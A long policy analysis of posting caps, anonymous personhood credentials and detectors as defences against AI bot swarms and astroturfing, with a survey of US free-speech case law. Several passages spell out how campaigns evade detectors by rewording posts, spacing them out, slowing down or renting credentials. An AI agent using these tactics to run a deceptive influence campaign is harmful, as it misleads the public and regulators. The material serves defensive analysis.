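About 850 million people have no official identification document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep a credential. A cap that relied on government documents would silence some of the people with the least political influence.

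Adler and colleagues reply that issuers need not rely on government documents, since people could vouch for one another or use biometrics. They also think platforms could require credentials only for extra features. For a posting limit, this could mean giving people without a credential a smaller allowance. But if accounts without a credential could post ten times a day, an operator with 10,000 fake accounts could still publish 100,000 posts a day for about $50, at the prices and account life used earlier. The platform could instead let everyone post but recommend posts from credentialed accounts more widely. This would reduce the harm to people without documents but not remove it.

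Biometrics include more people but create a different risk, because nobody can replace a stolen iris scan. Any issuer has to keep some record of who has enrolled so that it can refuse a second credential. Some governments have restricted World's data collection on the grounds that it broke local law, though they have since lifted some of the restrictions. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that a digital rights activist considered the basis for World's growth in Latin America dubious. A credential based on a passport or tax number avoids collecting new biometric data, but it excludes people who have neither.

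### Renting a person

An operator who cannot forge credentials can pay people for theirs. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent each.

A cap per credential makes this much more expensive than buying fake accounts. To publish 100,000 posts a day under a cap of 50, an operator would need 2,000 people. At $5 a month each, they would cost $10,000 a month, or about $330 a day instead of $10. If the platform accepted four issuers, 500 people could supply the 2,000 credentials. A government could afford either, but it would have to recruit hundreds of people and rely on all of them to keep quiet.

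The cryptography also stops a person from selling the same allowance twice. If two buyers use copies of the same dispenser, they will soon spend the same token, which gets the second post refused and reveals the owner's key. Regular checks that the owner still controls the credential make long rentals harder, because the owner has to cooperate each time.

Theft is harder to prevent. If owners can easily cancel a stolen credential and get a new one, thieves have less reason to steal it. But an issuer that replaces credentials too readily may give one person several.

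### Issuers, platforms and dissidents

The anonymity that protects users also makes it hard to catch a dishonest issuer. Suppose a government has issued credentials to 10 million citizens and secretly makes another 10,000 for its propaganda staff. Under a daily cap of 50 posts per credential, the staff could publish 500,000 posts a day, and platforms could not tell them from ordinary citizens. Comparing the number of credentials with the population would not reveal the extra 0.1%, so auditors would have to inspect the enrolment records. Platforms could refuse credentials from an issuer they did not trust, but this would also exclude the honest citizens who hold them.

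Platforms would gain power as well. Someone whose account is suspended today can usually open another one, but a suspension tied to a credential would follow the person. This would help against spammers but be harsh on people suspended by mistake, so time limits on suspensions and a right of appeal would matter more than they do now.

Dissidents have the most to lose from credentials. A hostile government could refuse to issue them one, or ban the equipment that a foreign issuer needs. If most people had credentials, readers might assume that posts from anyone without one came from bots. Even people who have a credential may not believe it protects them, since few can check the cryptography and websites can still track them through their browsers. In the United States, a law requiring credentials would also have to respect the constitutional right to speak anonymously.

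The main reply is that the alternative may be worse. Adler and colleagues expect that platforms and governments overwhelmed by AI accounts will otherwise start checking legal identities, and they point to a Chinese proposal to link online activity to legal identities. A credential that hides the person's name is clearly better than that, but compared with an internet where anyone can post without proving anything, it adds a new risk for people who already have good reasons to be careful.

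### Can an AI agent use a person's allowance?

Adler and colleagues think people should be able to use their credentials to vouch for AI agents. A website could then tell that a real person was behind an agent, and that several agents belonged to the same person, without learning the person's name. If an agent caused harm, the website could stop the agent's owner from vouching for others.

Companies are already selling tools that link AI agents to people. Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to check that a human approved an AI system's action, according to Axios. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World's new tools for banks include verification of AI agents. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, describes a product from the company Token that uses a person's fingerprint for the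 same purpose. But approval does not limit quantity, because a person can approve 10,000 posts as easily as one.

Limits on the agents themselves are at an earlier stage. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from April, proposes anonymous limits on how many requests each agent may make to a website. Websites could not use it to block particular agents or audit their behaviour, because both require telling agents apart. The version it works out in detail relies on ARC, which the working group abandoned three months later. Cloudflare, which supports anonymous credentials for agents, says the standards work is in its early stages.

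If an agent's posts count towards its owner's allowance, a per-identity cap still prevents one person from posing as thousands, but it no longer keeps the total number of posts low. The median American Twitter user in Pew's 2019 study posted twice a month. A cap of 50 posts a day allows 1,500 a month, so an agent could post 750 times as much on that person's behalf. If a campaign's 10,000 supporters all lent it their agents, it could publish 500,000 posts a day, with a real and willing person behind each account.

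A platform could give agents a smaller allowance than people, but it would then have to tell whether a person or an agent wrote each post. A personhood credential would not help, because it shows only that a person opened the account. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, but an agent could easily avoid this by posting only during the day.

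## Do volume limits work better than judging each output?

Whether volume limits are worth their drawbacks depends on how well the alternatives work. A platform can judge each message or look for groups of accounts that act together. Either method could catch an AI swarm whose accounts all stay below a posting cap, but both wrongly flag some real people.

### Why an accurate detector flags mostly innocent posts

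Suppose that 1% of posts are manipulative, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about manipulative and innocent posts alike. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 are manipulative and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 innocent posts, or 495, so there are about five innocent posts for each manipulative one it catches. If p is the share of posts that are manipulative and a is the detector's accuracy, this ratio is

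(1 − p) × (1 − a) ÷ (p × a)

The result depends heavily on how rare manipulation is. If a fifth of all posts were manipulative, the same detector would flag one innocent post for every five manipulative ones. If 1% were, most of its flags would be correct only if it flagged fewer than one in a hundred innocent posts.

Software can judge posts cheaply. With 500 tokens of instructions, a 60-token post and a ten-token verdict, Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $61 per million posts, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. That is $6,100 a day for a platform with 100 million daily posts. Human review would cost far more. The detector would flag 5.9 million posts a day, and if a person spent one minute checking each, the platform would need about 12,000 full-time reviewers, whereas a posting cap only requires counting posts. Without those reviewers, the platform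 would wrongly penalize almost five million posts a day.

A platform can reduce these errors by judging accounts instead of single posts. Suppose it acts only when the detector flags at least five of an account's last 20 posts. An innocent account would reach five flags by chance about 0.26% of the time. Among 10,000 accounts, of which 100 post nothing but manipulation, the platform would catch all 100 and wrongly accuse about 26 others. These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent, but someone whose writing style resembles a bot's will trigger it repeatedly. An operator can also evade the rule by mixing in harmless posts. If only two of an account's 20 posts are manipulative, the rule catches it about 5% of the time.

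### What detectors can recognise

Detectors of AI-written text can work well on long documents. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran a commercial detector from Pangram Labs on more than 50,000 randomly chosen Amazon e-books. It found almost no AI writing in books released before the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, which suggests it rarely mistakes human books for AI ones. The share it flagged as AI rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

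A social media post gives a detector far less text. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish real posts on the messaging app Telegram from a language model's imitations. It scored an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the classifier was trained on output from the same model, and part of the score reflects changing news, since the same method scored 0.66 at separating real posts from different months.

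Recognising AI text would not identify manipulation, because many people use AI for legitimate work. In an April 2025 survey that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% of 1,229 authors used AI in their work. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) points out that scientists whose first language is not English once had to pay for writing help that AI now gives everyone. A rule against AI text would hurt these scientists and would not stop propagandists from hiring writers.

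Bot detectors judge accounts, often partly by their text. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2019 to 2024. Some studies reported more than 98% accuracy, while others found that bots using language models evaded detection up to 29.6% of the time.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, measured how much worse a detector performs when bots write more like humans, using 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled as human or bot. A classifier that used only text had an AUC of 0.842. This fell to 0.785 after Katyal edited the bots' posts to contain as many links, hashtags and capital letters as human posts usually do. In a harsher test, which shifted the text measurements directly towards human values, it fell to 0.466, worse than guessing. The milder test did not change the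 wording, as a real language model would.

A classifier that used account age, follower counts and similar records instead of the text scored 0.977, so rewriting posts could not affect its results. This is encouraging, but the data are old. Almost half of the human accounts but only 1% of the bots had Twitter's verified badge, which X now sells. The bot accounts were also almost 1,000 days younger on average, but an operator can close that gap by buying old accounts.

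Even this classifier would flag more people than bots on a platform where bots are rare. Bots made up 43% of the accounts in Katyal's dataset, far more than on most platforms. The published figures imply that the classifier caught 89% of the bots and wrongly flagged 5% of the humans. At those rates, if 1% of accounts were bots, it would flag between five and six people for every bot it caught.

Posting rate alone was also a poor test for bots in Katyal's data. The bots averaged 25.7 posts a day and the humans 4.8, but rates varied so much within each group that they barely separated the two. Both averages are below X's cap of 50.

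### Looking for accounts that act together

Detecting coordination does not require deciding whether a message is true. The usual signals are identical text, shared links and posts made at the same time. Researchers rarely know for certain which real accounts belong to a campaign, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis invented their own campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025, then added groups of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels to copies of the data. Each fake channel wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story.

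Three of the standard methods failed as soon as the campaign took simple precautions:

| Signal | AUC against a careless campaign | AUC after the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 when each channel reworded the story |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 when posts were up to six hours apart |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than guessing when there was no link |

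A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign that pushed its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, and it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. Each of these fake channels wrote only 14 posts a day in total, so X's cap would not have affected any of them.

Campaigns evaded the detector by slowing down. When each channel pushed a vague rumour once a day, at most one of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious was fake. To catch 80% of the channels in the best-disguised campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, or about 30 real channels for eight fake ones. Its errors also varied by political group, wrongly flagging 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian ones, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. A cruder detector that compared words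 had the opposite bias during the war with Iran, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so these percentages are rough.

The detectors confused real channels with fake ones mainly when the real channels repeated the same news agencies or state media. Real movements pose the same problem, because supporters share slogans, react to the same events and copy one another. A successful campaign makes the problem worse, because ordinary channels start repeating its story. In a simulation where a language model also played the ordinary channels, some of them did this, and the detector then flagged many of them as part of the campaign.

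The simulation also showed how detection could get worse as more people write with AI. Because one model wrote all the ordinary posts, they were about 40 times as similar to one another as real posts were, and no detector could pick out the campaign. The simulation overstates the danger, since real people use different models and give them different instructions.

### Institutions that capped submissions

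Many institutions have relied on the effort of writing to keep the number of applications manageable. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) gives figures for twelve government services around the world whose applications or complaints surged after ChatGPT appeared, though AI may not be the only cause.

AI also makes the text less useful to whoever judges it. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites a study of 5 million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. With AI available, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded fell by 51%. Employers relied on applicants' work history instead, much as Katyal's better classifier relied on an account's history.

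The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year since September 2025. NIH (2025) said that large numbers of applications from one person could strain its reviewers, and that it had evidence that AI tools had let researchers submit more than 40 in a single round. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024.

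A cap of six applications per person suits NIH because applicants must give their real names and apply through an institution, which makes it hard to pose as several researchers. The cap stops someone from sending 40 applications, but the 98.7% of applicants who were already within the limit could use AI to write more and still not exceed it. NIH has not published any measurement of the cap's effect. It also still judges text, refusing applications that AI has substantially written and using detection software to look for them.

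In September 2023, Amazon limited authors who self-publish through Kindle Direct Publishing to three new titles a day. It said it wanted to prevent abuse but had not seen a spike in new books, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. It expected the limit to affect very few publishers and let them ask for exceptions. Amazon already had a looser limit, which it refused to disclose to The Guardian, as Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day* reports. It initially kept the new number secret too, and told ALLi, an association of self-published authors, that secrecy would let it respond to events quickly. A secret limit is also harder for a spammer to stay just below, but authors cannot check whether Amazon applies it evenly.

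Monthly e-book releases on Amazon roughly doubled despite its cap of three books a day per account. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's research, puts them at 140,000–150,000 during 2023 and about 300,000 by late 2025. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the cap, but it was too loose to control the total. At three books a day, about 3,300 accounts could have published all 300,000 in a month.

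A stricter cap would have kept out some books that readers valued. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books attracted fewer readers on average, but estimate that these books still raised the value readers got from the e-book market by about 7% in 2025. Authors who had published before ChatGPT did not publish less afterwards. Most of the AI books had few readers, so Amazon's customers were already avoiding many of them.

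Since October 2025, the computer science section of the research archive arXiv has accepted survey articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference has already reviewed them (Singh, 2025). Relying on outside reviewers saves arXiv from reading these papers itself, but excludes good papers by people who have not yet found a publisher.

### Comments to agencies and emails to officials

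Public consultations are an obvious target for flooding, because officials may treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion. In June 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against rules that would have reduced sales of gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, which sells AI-powered advocacy software. The consultant who hired CiviClick said in a sponsored article that the emails had "made a massive difference in turning the tide".

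It is unclear how many of the comments were fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulator contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed sending their comments, and three said they knew nothing about theirs. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign.

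Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the named constituents had not sent them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes emails sent to San Francisco Bay Area air-quality officials through another platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten used people's names without their consent. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports seemingly fake messages against renewable energy in several American communities.

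A limit of one comment per name would have changed little in Los Angeles, because the comments carried thousands of different names. The regulator found several messages sent from a single CiviClick email address under different people's names. A limit per address would have stopped those, but the company could have used more addresses. Such a limit could also block honest advocacy groups that send messages on behalf of their members.

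A per-identity cap would have stopped anyone from using a stranger's name without that person's credential. But it would have let through comments from real supporters, including 20,000 copies of one letter. It would also have excluded residents without a credential, unless the regulator let them comment in person. A less drastic step would be to count a comment only after the supposed sender confirms it. The regulator is considering a secure comment portal.

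Inflating the comment count can take even less effort than writing fake comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the federal website regulations.gov could claim to speak for up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a proposal with 310 comments, and its total passed one million by the next day. News reports had said that 500,000 people commented on a proposal about research grants, when the site had received about 164,000 comments. A limit of one comment per person would not have prevented the inflation, since a single comment was enough to cause it. The agency that runs the site removed the question about how many people a commenter represented.

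Federal agencies have less reason than a local board to be swayed by the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to answer public comments for the government, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies have to respond to the distinct arguments. Software can group thousands of copies of a letter so that an official answers it once, whoever sent it. If each AI-written comment adds a plausible new argument, the comments are harder to group, and an official has to read them all. A cap on comments per person would limit that workload.

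A California law signed in September 2026 instead provides that AI systems do not count as a "person" under the state's public-records and open-meetings laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee had warned that AI-generated comments and requests could drown out the public. The law sets no numerical limit, so officials who want to disregard a comment because AI sent it must first recognise that AI sent it. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people that receives 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. Accepting only one comment per verified resident would keep that city's total below 10,000.

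### Letting the cap decide whom to check

The table compares the three approaches. The error figures come from different tests and examples, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | Judging each message | Limiting volume | Detecting coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against real people | About 5 innocent posts per manipulative one, if 1% are manipulative | About 2 people per bot at a cap of 100 posts a day, though they lose only some posts | Almost none with busy campaigns, about 4 real channels per fake one with quiet ones |
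| Ways to evade it | Reword posts, or hide them among harmless ones | Use more accounts | Reword posts, spread them out and post less |
| Cost | Low for software, very high for human review | Almost nothing | Moderate, since analysts need to check the results |
| Speed | Seconds for software, hours for people | Immediate | Slow, since accounts must first post enough to compare |
| Room for political abuse | Choosing which claims are manipulative | Choosing the number and the exemptions | Choosing which movements to call coordinated |

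A platform can combine these methods so that one reduces the errors of another. In the earlier example, a platform has a million people and 10,000 bots, of which 1,000 post very fast. A bot detector that is right 95% of the time would catch 9,500 bots if run on every account, but it would also flag 50,000 people.

The platform could instead run the detector only on accounts that reach a cap of 100 posts a day. These would be the 1,000 fast bots and about 2,200 people, so almost a third of the accounts it checks would be bots, instead of 1%. The detector would catch 950 bots and wrongly flag 110 people. The platform could then raise the cap for the accounts that weren't flagged, including the football fan on the night of a cup final. Those accounts would also include the 50 fast bots that the detector missed, so the platform should double the cap instead of removing it. With a cap of 200,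 those bots could publish 10,000 posts a day in total, compared with 50,000 without a limit.

This combination would miss the other 9,000 bots, which post only 11 times a day. Finding them requires looking for coordination, and even an imperfect search would restrict them. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's test, a channel that pushed its story four times a day was easy to find, but one that pushed it once a day was not. An operator who slowed to once a day to avoid detection would need four times as many channels to push the story as often, and the larger group might be easier to notice.

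Neither a volume cap nor a search for coordination would stop one account from posting one forged document. Someone has to read the document to catch the forgery, and a platform could have people review posts carefully if it sent them only the few that were spreading widely.

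## Is a limit on quantity a limit on speech under US law?

A platform is free to cap posts, but a law requiring the same cap would have to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a law that limits how often people may post online, and its closest decisions differ. In cases about election spending and door-to-door visits, it treated limits on the amount of speech as limits on speech, but in cases about noise and, recently, TikTok, it let governments restrict the means of speaking for reasons unrelated to the message.

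### Spending limits and the quantity of expression

In 1974, Congress barred individuals and groups from spending more than $1,000 a year to support or oppose a particular federal candidate. A full-page advertisement in a big-city newspaper cost nearly $7,000 at the time. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down this and other spending limits because a limit on spending "necessarily reduces the quantity of expression". With less money, a campaigner can raise fewer issues, discuss them in less depth and reach fewer people, and a cap on posts has the same effects more directly.

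In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on donations to candidates. A gift signals support whether it is $50 or $5,000, so the Court called a limit on its size only a "marginal restriction" on the donor's own speech. A rule against reposting the same item many times from one account might fit this reasoning, since the tenth repost repeats the approval the first expressed. A cap on original posts would not fit, because each post can say something new.

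*Buckley* also weakens the defence that caps stop a few prolific speakers from drowning out everyone else. Supporters of the spending limits had argued that the limits would even out people's influence over elections, but the Court held that restricting some speakers to raise the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". A legislature would therefore do better to argue that spam makes search results useless to readers than that heavy posters have too much influence.

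A majority of the Supreme Court still accepts this reasoning. On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, the Court voted six to three to strike down limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion opens with *Buckley*'s passage on the quantity of expression. The majority overturned a 2001 decision that had upheld the limits, and held that the government could use measures that restricted less speech to stop donors from evading contribution limits.

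Some caps could survive *Buckley*. The limits the Court rejected there applied only to election spending, so they singled out political speech. They also restricted nearly every way of reaching the public, because newspapers, television, meeting halls and leaflets all cost money. A cap on one platform leaves the others open. But a law that counted a person's posts across all platforms, as a shared system of anonymous tokens would allow, would be much more like the limits in *Buckley*.

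### Doorbells and yard signs

People who knock on strangers' doors have won similar cases. Struthers, an Ohio steel town where many people worked nights and slept during the day, banned ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets, and it fined Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, for doing so. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the Court reversed her conviction because householders who wanted to be left alone could put up a sign, so the city had no need to decide for all of them.

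The village of Stratton, also in Ohio, required people to get a free permit from the mayor's office before going door to door. The Court struck this down too, eight to one, in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002). The requirement ended anonymous and spontaneous visits, covered religious and political visitors as well as salespeople, and did little to prevent the fraud and burglary that worried the village.

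Social media users have something like Martin's sign, since they can block or mute an account. A court could ask why a legislature should cap someone's posts when each reader can already stop them. This is a good argument when the posts come from one person, but it is weaker against an AI swarm, because a sign turns away every caller while a block removes one account out of a thousand. The "AI shields" that Schroeder and colleagues propose would work more like the sign, letting users hide posts that probably come from a swarm. A cap would be harder to defend if the government had not tried something like these shields.

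In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down an Arlington County, Virginia, rule that allowed only two temporary signs in each front yard. The court treated the limit as content-neutral, and the county had a genuine interest in tidy streets and safe traffic. But the court found that the limit restricted too much speech to serve that interest, because a household might support more than two candidates, or its members might disagree about them.

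### Loudspeakers, dollars and data

The main precedent for caps is *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), which concerned a ban in Trenton, New Jersey, on vehicles that broadcast "loud and raucous noises" on its streets. Charles Kovacs was convicted after apparently using a sound truck to comment on a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Reed's lead opinion, which only two other justices joined, reasoned that a passer-by can refuse a leaflet, while someone at home or in the street is "practically helpless to escape" a loudspeaker. Reed accepted that sound trucks reach many people cheaply, but did not think this gave anyone a right to use them so loudly.

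Reed thought that a city which banned all amplifiers, however quiet, would probably violate the Constitution, and he noted that sound trucks could still use parks and other open spaces. He also distinguished *Saia v. New York* (1948), where the Court struck down a ban on loudspeakers because the police chief could grant exceptions and the ordinance gave him no standards for doing so. Giving an official the discretion Twitter had to decide which weather and transport services deserved free automated posting would conflict with *Saia*.

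Defenders of the spending limits in *Buckley* relied on *Kovacs*, arguing that if a city may limit a sound truck's decibels, Congress may limit campaign spending. The Court answered in a footnote that Trenton had limited how people could use sound trucks but not how much they could use them, whereas the spending limits restricted the amount of communication.

A daily posting cap limits how much a person can say, which the loudness limit in *Kovacs* did not. Kovacs could have turned down his loudspeaker and talked all day, but someone who has used up 50 posts cannot post again until the next day. Delaying the 51st post or ranking it lower comes closer to a loudness limit, because the message still appears, so a legislature that wanted to rely on *Kovacs* should require one of these instead of blocking the post. For a reporter covering a protest, though, a delay of several hours may be as bad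 as a block.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) offers more recent support. Congress had barred American app stores and hosting services from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. When the company and a group of users sued, the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, classed the law as content-neutral and unanimously upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. The Court relied on the government's interest in keeping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, an interest that did not depend on what those users posted.

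Two parts of the decision in *TikTok v. Garland* would help defend a volume rule. First, Congress wanted to keep China from collecting Americans' data, but it also worried that China might manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok, which is much closer to a concern about content. The Court held that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone, so the second purpose did not trigger strict scrutiny. A legislature that wanted to reduce both congestion and misinformation could make the same argument if its records showed that it would have acted on congestion alone. Second, the Court allowed Congress to single out one company because of a special characteristic, its control by a foreign adversary. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and a rule about who owns an app does not limit how much anyone says.

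### How a count becomes a content rule

The ordinance in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) consisted largely of numerical limits. Gilbert allowed signs carrying ideological messages of up to 20 square feet, with no time limit. Political signs could be up to 32 square feet in some places, but only around elections. Signs directing people to an event, such as a church service, could be no more than six square feet. An organiser could put at most four of them on one property, no earlier than 12 hours before the event, and had to remove them within an hour after it ended.

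Gilbert's limit of four signs, displayed for up to 13 hours plus the length of the event, was a volume rule. The town lost because its limits differed by the subject of the sign. If the same limit had applied to every temporary sign, the Court would probably have reviewed it under the more lenient test for content-neutral rules.

An exemption can make a posting cap content-based. Suppose a state limits everyone to 50 posts a day but exempts posts about emergencies. The exemption is sensible and popular, but it requires someone to decide whether a post concerns an emergency. Congress made the robocall law content-based in the same way when it exempted calls that collect debts owed to the government. A token bucket that lets people save unused posts for later would make the emergency exemption unnecessary.

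A volume cap can also be content-based because of how it defines the speech it covers. A cap on "political" posts is content-based because it names a subject. *Reed* also treats a law as content-based if it defines speech by its function or purpose, so a cap on "persuasive" posts would have the same defect, as would a rule for AI systems that "attempt to influence opinions."

*City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), which concerned signs on and off a business's premises, allows officials to read a message if they use the words only to apply a neutral distinction, such as location. By the same reasoning, a platform could read posts to check whether two are identical, or whether a post is a reply, without judging their subject. Deciding whether two differently worded posts make the same argument would be much harder to defend. The Court also warned that a legislature cannot escape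 strict scrutiny by replacing an obvious distinction based on subject with one based on purpose that serves as a proxy for it.

### Friction as a rule of time, place and manner

Frischmann and Benesch make the fullest case for treating such limits as ordinary regulation. They compare deliberate friction online to permits for marches, rules that keep adult theatres out of residential areas, and laws against using megaphones in the middle of the night. Their examples of friction include a delay before a post appears and a question that checks whether a user has understood something before clicking. They argue that courts should review rules requiring such friction under intermediate scrutiny if the rules are content-neutral. They also think such rules may work better online than in towns, because one rule covers a large and varied population and leaves less room for the local politics that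 have distorted some ordinances.

They discuss two rules of this kind that would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, to show the limits of what a government could attempt.

Posting caps are close to that limit. Most of the rules that Frischmann and Benesch cite move speech to another hour or place, or slow it down, while a cap ends it for the day. The doctrine also grew up around streets and parks, which governments own and have to share out among marchers, motorists and residents. Courts have extended it to private land through zoning, so a platform's private ownership does not by itself rule out applying it to posting caps. But a zoning rule applies to only part of a town, while a state's cap on X posts would apply to the whole platform.

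Content-neutral laws can also fail intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The majority considered the law content-neutral but held that the state had not shown that it had seriously tried measures that restricted less speech, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. Courts would similarly ask a state defending a posting cap whether it had seriously tried enforcing rules against fake accounts.

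### Whether a machine's words are speech

All these cases involved human speakers. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that a generative model's outputs are different because no one with First Amendment rights communicates through them. They are not the developer's speech, because developers build models to say almost anything and cannot predict what they will say. They are not the user's speech either, because the person who asks a question is not the one who answers it. The model itself has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights come from the people who make it up, so the company cannot have a right that none of them has.

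Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks people's interests in listening to AI and in using it as a tool both deserve some protection from government regulation. For limits on using AI as a tool, he proposes intermediate scrutiny, as with loudspeakers. For limits on listening, he proposes a much weaker test from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). In that case, the government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. Mandel had no First Amendment rights, and the Court held that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason was enough to override the academics' wish to hear him.

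In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Mandel's case. He agrees that a chatbot has no more rights than a toaster, but notes that the Court recognised the academics' rights as listeners. He thinks the government won only because countries have unusual power over who may enter. Salib replies that in another immigration case, the Court gave strong protection to a labour organiser who was already in the United States and so had speech rights. He adds that the Court also deferred to the government's limits on journalists' interviews with prisoners, in a case unrelated to immigration.

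Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, consider listeners' rights the best reason to protect what AI writes. People have a right to read Aristotle, for example, even though the dead have no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for communist propaganda sent from abroad, relying on their right to receive it. (Salib reads the case as one about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.) Volokh and colleagues also compare AI to a camera, which has no rights but helps its owner speak. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects that having a listener does not make something speech, just as hearing a tree fall does not make the crash speech. But it accepts that a person who uses a model to amplify their own words keeps full protection.

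This dispute matters much less for volume rules than its participants' language suggests. Volokh and colleagues worry mainly about laws that stop AI from criticising the government or discussing abortion, which would face strict scrutiny if AI output were ordinary speech. A content-neutral cap would face only intermediate scrutiny even then, as it would if a court treated AI as a tool. Only Salib's category of pure listening would make a cap easier to defend. His approach would also give legislatures more freedom to write content rules for AI, which would remove one of the main reasons to prefer volume rules.

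Listeners' rights can also support a cap. If someone searches X for news of a protest and finds 19 betting advertisements and one genuine post, the advertisements keep them from finding the news they wanted. *Buckley* prevents a government from restricting one speaker to give another more influence, but it less clearly prevents a government from keeping search results usable.

### Garcia and the pace of human oversight

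Few courts have ruled on these theories, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) describes scholars as still divided. The best-known decision came in May 2025, in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. The company invoked the First Amendment. The federal judge in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but she let the company argue on behalf of its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

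Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, proposes a test that would depend partly on volume. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she borrows from the US Copyright Office, which refuses to register works that a machine created on its own. Courts would ask how much a person contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten an article would pass the test, but a campaign worker who tells a swarm of agents to write, post and refine thousands of messages without shaping any of them would fail.

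Crawford would presume that people using AI are speaking if they can show a meaningful contribution, for example through drafts or chat logs. Crawford would presume the opposite for output "at a pace or scale no human could meaningfully oversee". An operator could rebut that second presumption, for instance by showing that the system carried out detailed instructions and that people audited the results.

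Crawford gives no number, but a rough one can be estimated. A person who spends one minute checking each post could approve 480 in an eight-hour day. A swarm of 1,000 accounts that each post ten times a day would need 21 full-time reviewers, so one operator could not check all its posts. X's cap of 50 posts a day is far below what one person could approve. Crawford's presumption could therefore support a limit of several hundred posts a day for each operator, but not one of 50 for everybody. The limit would apply to the swarm only after someone had connected its accounts, since each one alone posts slowly enough for a person to manage.

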